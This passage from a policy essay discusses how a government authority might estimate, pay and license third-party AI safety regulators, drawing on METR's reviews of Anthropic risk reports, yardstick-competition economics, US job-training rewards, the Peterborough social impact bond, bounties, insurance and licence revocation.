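Companies have little reason to invent an embarrassing admission like this, so it is close to conclusive evidence that METR helped uncover the error. The word "accelerate" suggests that at least some of the changes would have come later anyway. If so, METR's contribution to those changes is the time gained, which Anthropic did not estimate. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) also credits Anthropic's internal review team, but METR had seen a draft of that team's review, so the two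 searches were not separate.

METR counted 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of its review, and 3 significant and 9 minor issues in the final version. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so the drop of 11 is not an exact count of the issues Anthropic fixed. The risk was low according to both reviews, so METR can't be said to have prevented any particular failure.

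An outside finding can improve a document without any sign that it made a system safer. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports no remaining issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, though METR based it on changes it expected the company to make. A licensing authority should not count such a correction as a prevented incident.

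In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disputed one of Anthropic's judgements. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic later tightens its safeguards, an evaluator would need dated records of the company's plans to tell whether METR's view was the reason.

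### Accounts that favour the regulator

The main objection to tracing individual findings is that interested parties can easily give a self-serving account. A regulator whose licence is at stake will choose its best findings, describe each as a disaster averted and omit the flaws it missed. A developer that likes its lenient regulator may support that account, while one that resents its regulator can insist it would have found everything anyway.

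Confidentiality makes such stories hard to check. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it removed nothing. METR's heavily redacted October assessment of the company included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are but cannot judge the missing evidence.

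It helps to decide which records and tests to use before anyone knows the result. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* introduces contribution tracing, which gives evaluators explicit criteria for collecting evidence and measuring their confidence in a claim. One aim is to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports a favoured explanation. The article's example is a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

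Similarly, before seeing a client's log, Regulator A could deposit its own findings, predict which of them the client had missed, and state what evidence would refute its claim. The authority would then choose cases at random from A's complete log and also examine failures that A did not foresee.

METR has taken a small step in this direction. In March 2026, it published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences between the reviews (METR, 2026), so readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic revised the report.

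Advance predictions also let the authority check A's judgement over time. Suppose A predicts that a client has missed 12 of A's 20 most serious findings, but the client missed only 5 according to its log. The authority should then be sceptical of A's similar claims about clients that kept no log. A could also predict how often attackers will try to use each flaw in the year after its repair. If A regularly predicts ten attempts and the logs record only one, its estimates of the thefts it prevented are probably far too high.

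## Using the estimate to license and pay regulators

Once a licensing authority has estimated a regulator's contribution, it has to decide whether the estimate should affect the regulator's licence or pay. Some people would say it should affect neither, and that the government should set a limit on incidents and act against anyone who exceeds it, without asking who deserves credit when incidents fall.

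### Absolute limits and contributions

Hadfield and Clark come close to this position, since the regulators they propose keep their licences by achieving outcomes that the government sets. An absolute limit protects the public directly and is easy to apply. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) explain that public bodies usually reward the level of an outcome instead of a programme's effect on it because this gives managers quick feedback and needs only routine records. Estimating effects can take years and tends to cause arguments about method.

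The opposing view is that an absolute limit rewards regulators for having easy clients. Suppose the limit is 15 incidents per million agent-hours, and two invented regulators, E and H, have these records:

| Regulator | Clients' rate without it | Clients' rate with it | Contribution | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| H | 40 | 20 | −20 | No |

A government that applied the limit to regulators would keep E, which has achieved nothing, and remove H, which has halved its clients' incidents. If H's clients then moved to E, their rate could return to 40. Other regulators would see H removed and turn away developers like H's clients. Heckman and colleagues call this cream skimming, which means selecting people who help meet a short-run target instead of those who would benefit most in the long run.

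The government can stop a developer with a high incident rate without punishing the regulator that was improving it. Defenders of the limit reasonably point out that a developer can't legally operate if no regulator will accept it. Perhaps a company with 40 incidents per million agent-hours shouldn't operate, but that is a reason to act against the developer rather than its regulator.

An absolute limit is the right test for whether a system may operate. A regulator that cut a client's rate from 400 to 200 would have contributed a great deal, but nobody should be using the product even at the lower rate. Contribution is the better test for which regulator keeps its licence, because the authority needs to know how the same clients would fare under another regulator.

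In the example, H's clients would have to restrict or suspend their agents until their rate fell below 15, while H kept its licence and continued working with them. H would lose income during a suspension, so the authority might have to pay regulators extra for taking on difficult clients. E could probably keep its licence too, if no rival would do better with such safe developers, but it would have no claim to a bonus.

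### Paying regulators relative to their peers

A new generation of models or a wave of attacks can change the incident rates of every regulator's clients at once. Relative performance evaluation judges each regulator against its peers, which removes the effect of these shared changes.

Suppose the luck that all regulators share has a variance of 9, and the luck peculiar to one regulator's clients has a variance of 4. A regulator judged on its own clients' rate then faces noise with a variance of 9 + 4 = 13. If the authority subtracts the average rate among n other regulators' clients, the shared luck cancels out. The regulator's own luck remains, and the subtraction adds the average of its peers' luck, which has a variance of 4/n. So

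noise after subtraction = individual variance × (1 + 1/n).

The noise falls from 13 to 4 × 1.25 = 5 with four peers, but only to 8 with one. The subtraction reduces the noise only if the shared variance is larger than the individual variance divided by the number of peers. If the shared variance were 0.5, comparing a regulator with four peers would raise the noise from 4.5 to 5.

Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that comparing people is useful only for the information it provides about their work, and that "competition per se is worthless". Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, found that paying people for relative performance is better than paying them for individual performance when uncertainty about the environment is large, as it probably is in AI.

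A local monopoly has little reason to cut its costs if the government lowers its price each time costs fall. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms, so that a firm keeps what it saves. An AI authority could likewise base a regulator's fee on how far its clients' incident rate falls below the average for its rivals' clients. Shleifer's scheme also works when firms differ in ways the government can observe, so the authority could adjust the fee for observable differences between regulators' clients.

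### Collusion and secrecy

Regulators could defeat this scheme by agreeing to do very little. If they all stopped running expensive tests, their clients' incident rates would rise together, and the authority would subtract the rise as an industry trend.

*Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2003) describes a test of this danger in a laboratory game with two firms. Each firm chose its own costs and benefited somewhat from waste. In one version, each firm's maximum price equalled the other firm's costs, which in theory gives the best result for society. In the other, the maximum price for both firms was the average of their costs, which gives each firm a weaker reason to cut costs.

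| | Price set by the other firm's costs | Price set by average costs |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's payoff if they compete | 144 | 353 |
| Each firm's payoff if they collude | 400 | 400 |
| Gain from colluding | 256 | 47 |

Players fully colluded more often in the first version, and total welfare was lower, even though that version was better in theory. If AI regulators behave the same way, the authority should be wary of a relative scheme that leaves them almost no profit when they compete honestly.

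Absolute limits on clients' incidents would restrict how far colluding regulators could let safety slip. The authority could also pay a regulator to expose an agreement to collude. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) modeled two identical firms and found that collusion was harder to sustain when the government rewarded the firm that told the truth.

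Paying regulators for relative performance can do harm even without collusion, because a regulator gains whenever its rivals' clients do badly. Suppose regulator A invents a test that prevents 4 incidents per million agent-hours at any developer. Keeping the test secret improves A's clients by 4 relative to everyone else's, but that advantage disappears if A publishes the test and every regulator adopts it. A would also have a reason to keep quiet about a flaw in a model that its rivals' clients use. The authority could require regulators to share dangerous flaws immediately and pay A for the incidents its test prevents elsewhere, using dated records to show who found what.

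Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal with the opposite incentive, under which AI companies would bear part of the cost of each other's catastrophic failures. This would give them a financial reason to monitor one another and share safety methods. But a company that shares its losses has less reason to prevent them. If six developers split every loss equally, each would pay only a sixth of the losses it caused.

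### Rewards in American job training

Under the US Job Training Partnership Act, the government rewarded levels in the hope of encouraging contributions. More than 600 local centres trained disadvantaged people for work. A centre received extra money for its budget if its recent trainees did well enough on short-term measures, such as wages and employment when they left and 13 weeks later.

*Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) used an experiment at 16 centres to compare these measures with the programme's actual effects. A lottery gave some accepted applicants access to training and excluded the others for 18 months. The study divided adult men and women into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as education and recent work, then examined whether the groups that scored best on the rewarded measures also gained most from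 training.

The rewards seem to have been nearly unrelated to how much good the training did. The study made 32 comparisons between a rewarded measure and a gain in earnings or employment, and the relationship was negative in 20 of them. No measure explained more than about 12 percent of the variation in gains. Among women, each extra dollar in a group's average hourly wage on leaving the programme was associated with a $578 smaller gain in earnings over 18 months. Few of these relationships were clearly different from zero, so it would be too strong to say that the programme paid centres for doing harm.

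Short-term measures can mislead. Good training may encourage someone to study further, which lowers their earnings at first. Similarly, an AI regulator could look bad at first if better monitoring raised the number of incidents reported at its clients.

Cream skimming, or choosing participants with better prospects, did less damage than its critics feared. On one set of assumptions, women across most of the earnings range gained about the same amount from the programme, roughly $800 over 18 months. AI authorities can't count on gains being this even across developers, because a capable regulator's work is wasted on developers that would be safe anyway.

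The experiment is a limited guide because its 16 centres volunteered and it could not measure whether the prospect of rewards made staff everywhere work harder. If so, the scheme may have been worth having even though it rewarded the wrong centres.

### The Peterborough prison bond

In 2010, the British government tried paying for an estimated contribution at Peterborough prison, using the world's first social impact bond. In such a bond, private investors pay for a service and the government repays them only if the service works. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Peterborough Social Impact Bond shown to cut reoffending and make investor returns* (2017) reports that seventeen investors committed £5 million. Their money funded the One Service, which supported men leaving the prison after sentences of less than a year.

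The Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough* sets out the terms. Investors would be paid early if any one cohort of about 1,000 men had 10 percent fewer reconvictions than a matched group from other prisons. Otherwise, they would be repaid at the end if the reduction across all cohorts was at least 7.5 percent.

| Cohort | Estimated reduction in reconvictions | Needed for payment | Paid? |
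|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.4% | 10% | No |
| Second | 9.7% | 10% | No |
| Both combined | 9.0% | 7.5% | Yes |

The investors got their money back with a return of just over 3 percent a year.

Two features of the contract would suit AI regulators well. The results included men who refused help, so the One Service could not improve its figures by working only with promising cases. The assessors also chose the comparison group without seeing who had been reconvicted. In *Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, Jolliffe and Hedderman (2014) matched 936 men from the first cohort with 9,360 from other prisons. It took 11 months to agree on the sample and obtain the data.

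The estimate was much less certain than the payment rule implied. In a trial run using men released in 2008, before the service existed, the Peterborough men had about 4 percent fewer reconvictions than the men they were matched with. That difference may have been due to chance, but subtracting it would roughly halve the first cohort's 8.4 percent reduction.

Dorsett (2017), in *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, examined how much the results depended on the details of the method. Using only the prisons common to both cohorts, he found a reduction of 6.7 percent for the second cohort under the original definition of the sample and 12.7 percent under a revised one. A separate attempt to repeat the first cohort's analysis gave a reduction of only 2.6 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant, but if the assessors had used the 2.6 percent figure, the combined reduction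 would have been about 6 percent and the investors would have received nothing.

If regulators were paid a fixed amount for each incident prevented, a small change in the estimate would cause a small change in pay, instead of determining whether a regulator gets everything or nothing. A licence is harder to grant in part, but the authority can limit how many clients a regulator may take if its contribution is in doubt.

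The Peterborough social impact bond ended early because a national reform extended supervision to all short-sentence prisoners. This removed the comparison group, according to Civil Society's *Peterborough social impact bond investors repaid in full*. Compulsory oversight of AI developers would also leave no unsupervised group for comparison.

### Bounties and vigilant incentives

Instead of estimating each regulator's contribution, the authority could pay regulators for catching unsafe developers. Bova and colleagues use a model of a regulatory market to show why this can fail. In the model, the government can't tell capable regulators from weak ones. It can offer a bounty, which pays a regulator for each unsafe company it catches, or a "vigilant" incentive, which pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe company.

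In their main example, being capable costs a regulator 1 unit more than being weak, and the government's payment is 1.2 units. With the detection rates given earlier, 60 percent for a capable regulator and zero for a weak one, the regulator's expected profit depends on its clients:

| Clients | Bounty, capable regulator | Bounty, weak regulator | Vigilant, capable regulator | Vigilant, weak regulator |
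|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a capable regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Under a bounty, a capable regulator that succeeds has nobody left to catch, so it spends 1 and earns nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing in good tools, and their clients become unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, a capable regulator keeps the payment and makes 0.2, while a weak one loses the payment because its clients misbehave unnoticed.

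For the vigilant incentive to work on these clients, the payment must satisfy

payment > extra cost of being capable ÷ (1 − p²),

where p is a weak regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. With p at zero, anything above 1 is enough. If weak regulators caught half of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, and 1.2 would no longer be enough.

A public ranking of regulators by the number of violations they report would work like a bounty. Bova and colleagues warn that bounties tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations, particularly when their clients behave well.

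Vigilant incentives don't solve the problem of easy clients. The largest profit in the table, 1.2, goes to a weak regulator whose clients would be safe anyway. The government must also discover the unsafe conduct that regulators miss, which it could do with back-checks, or weak regulators keep the money. If it pays too much, regulators may slow developers down even where the risk is too low to justify the delay.

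The model's main results assume 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. In the 2024 version of the paper, Bova and colleagues report that the benefits of the incentives weaken when there are only about 10 companies, which is still more than there are at the frontier.

### Making insurers pay for failures

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs that certify them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the party judging a developer's risk has its own money at stake.

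An insurer would profit from preventing incidents, but it could also profit from finding clients with lower claims. Suppose it charges a developer $12 million a year and expects to pay $10 million in claims. If it spends $1 million on testing and this reduces claims by $3 million, its profit rises from $2 million to $4 million. If it instead finds a client that pays the same premium but has only $7 million in claims, it makes $5 million without preventing any incidents. Insurance therefore rewards low losses relative to premiums, whether or not the insurer contributed to them.

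More accurate premiums would reduce the profit from picking safe clients. But insurers would have to know a lot about each developer to set them, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification methods that would have let insurers make their customers safer.

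Insurance has an advantage over relative pay when safety measures benefit several companies. An essay from LawAI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects its neighbours. The owner has no financial reason to care about that, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. An insurer of several AI developers would also gain by passing one developer's safety method to another.

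An insurer would have less reason to prevent the worst disasters, because it can't lose more than it has. An insurer with $2 billion would go bankrupt whether a disaster cost $2 billion or $100 billion.

### When to revoke a licence

An authority can mistakenly revoke a good regulator's licence or let a poor regulator keep one. Suppose regulator A's licence has four years left. If A is poor, its clients will have 15 more incidents a year than they would under a replacement, or 60 more in total. Whether A is good or poor, replacing it causes 20 incidents while the new regulator learns the clients' systems.

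| Decision | Extra incidents if A is good | Extra incidents if A is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 0 | 60 |
| Revoke A's licence | 20 | 20 |

Wrongly revoking the licence costs 20 incidents, and wrongly keeping A costs 60 − 20 = 40. The authority should revoke if

probability that A is poor > cost of wrongly revoking ÷ (cost of wrongly revoking + cost of wrongly keeping).

In this example, revoking A's license is better than keeping A when the probability that A is poor is above 20 ÷ (20 + 40), or one third. Suppose the authority starts with a 20 percent probability that A is poor, or odds of 1 to 4. It then gets back-checks and incident figures that are three times as likely if A is poor as if A is good. The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43 percent, so the authority should revoke the license. If the evidence had been only 1.5 times as likely, the probability would be 27 percent and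 A should stay.

The usual test of statistical significance does not account for these costs. At Peterborough, the 10 percent threshold was meant to ensure significance at the 95 percent level, according to the Center for Global Development, but the first cohort's 8.4 percent result was significant only at the 90 percent level. Requiring the 95 percent level may make sense for an early bonus, but an authority that required it before revoking a licence would leave many poor regulators in place.

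It could also give A another year under close supervision. If A is poor, this leads to 15 extra incidents during the year and 20 from the later change of regulator. If A is good, it leads to none. With a 43 percent probability that A is poor, the expected number of extra incidents is 15, compared with 20 for revoking now and about 26 for keeping A for the full term. Waiting is therefore best if the year's checks will show whether A is poor. Incident figures from four clients probably won't show this, but thorough back-checks might.

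Estimates of the harm from a wrong decision should include other regulators' reactions. If A loses its licence after taking on dangerous developers, its rivals may refuse such clients, which makes a wrongful revocation more harmful. The possibility of catastrophe makes wrongly keeping A more harmful too. If that mistake would be 99 times as harmful as wrongly revoking A's licence, a 1 percent chance that A is a poor regulator is enough to justify revoking it.

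That calculation assumes that the replacement would be better than A if A is a poor regulator. If the authority knows just as little about the replacement, revoking the licence adds the cost of switching without making a catastrophe less likely. The authority would do better to restrict the dangerous system while it learns more about both regulators.
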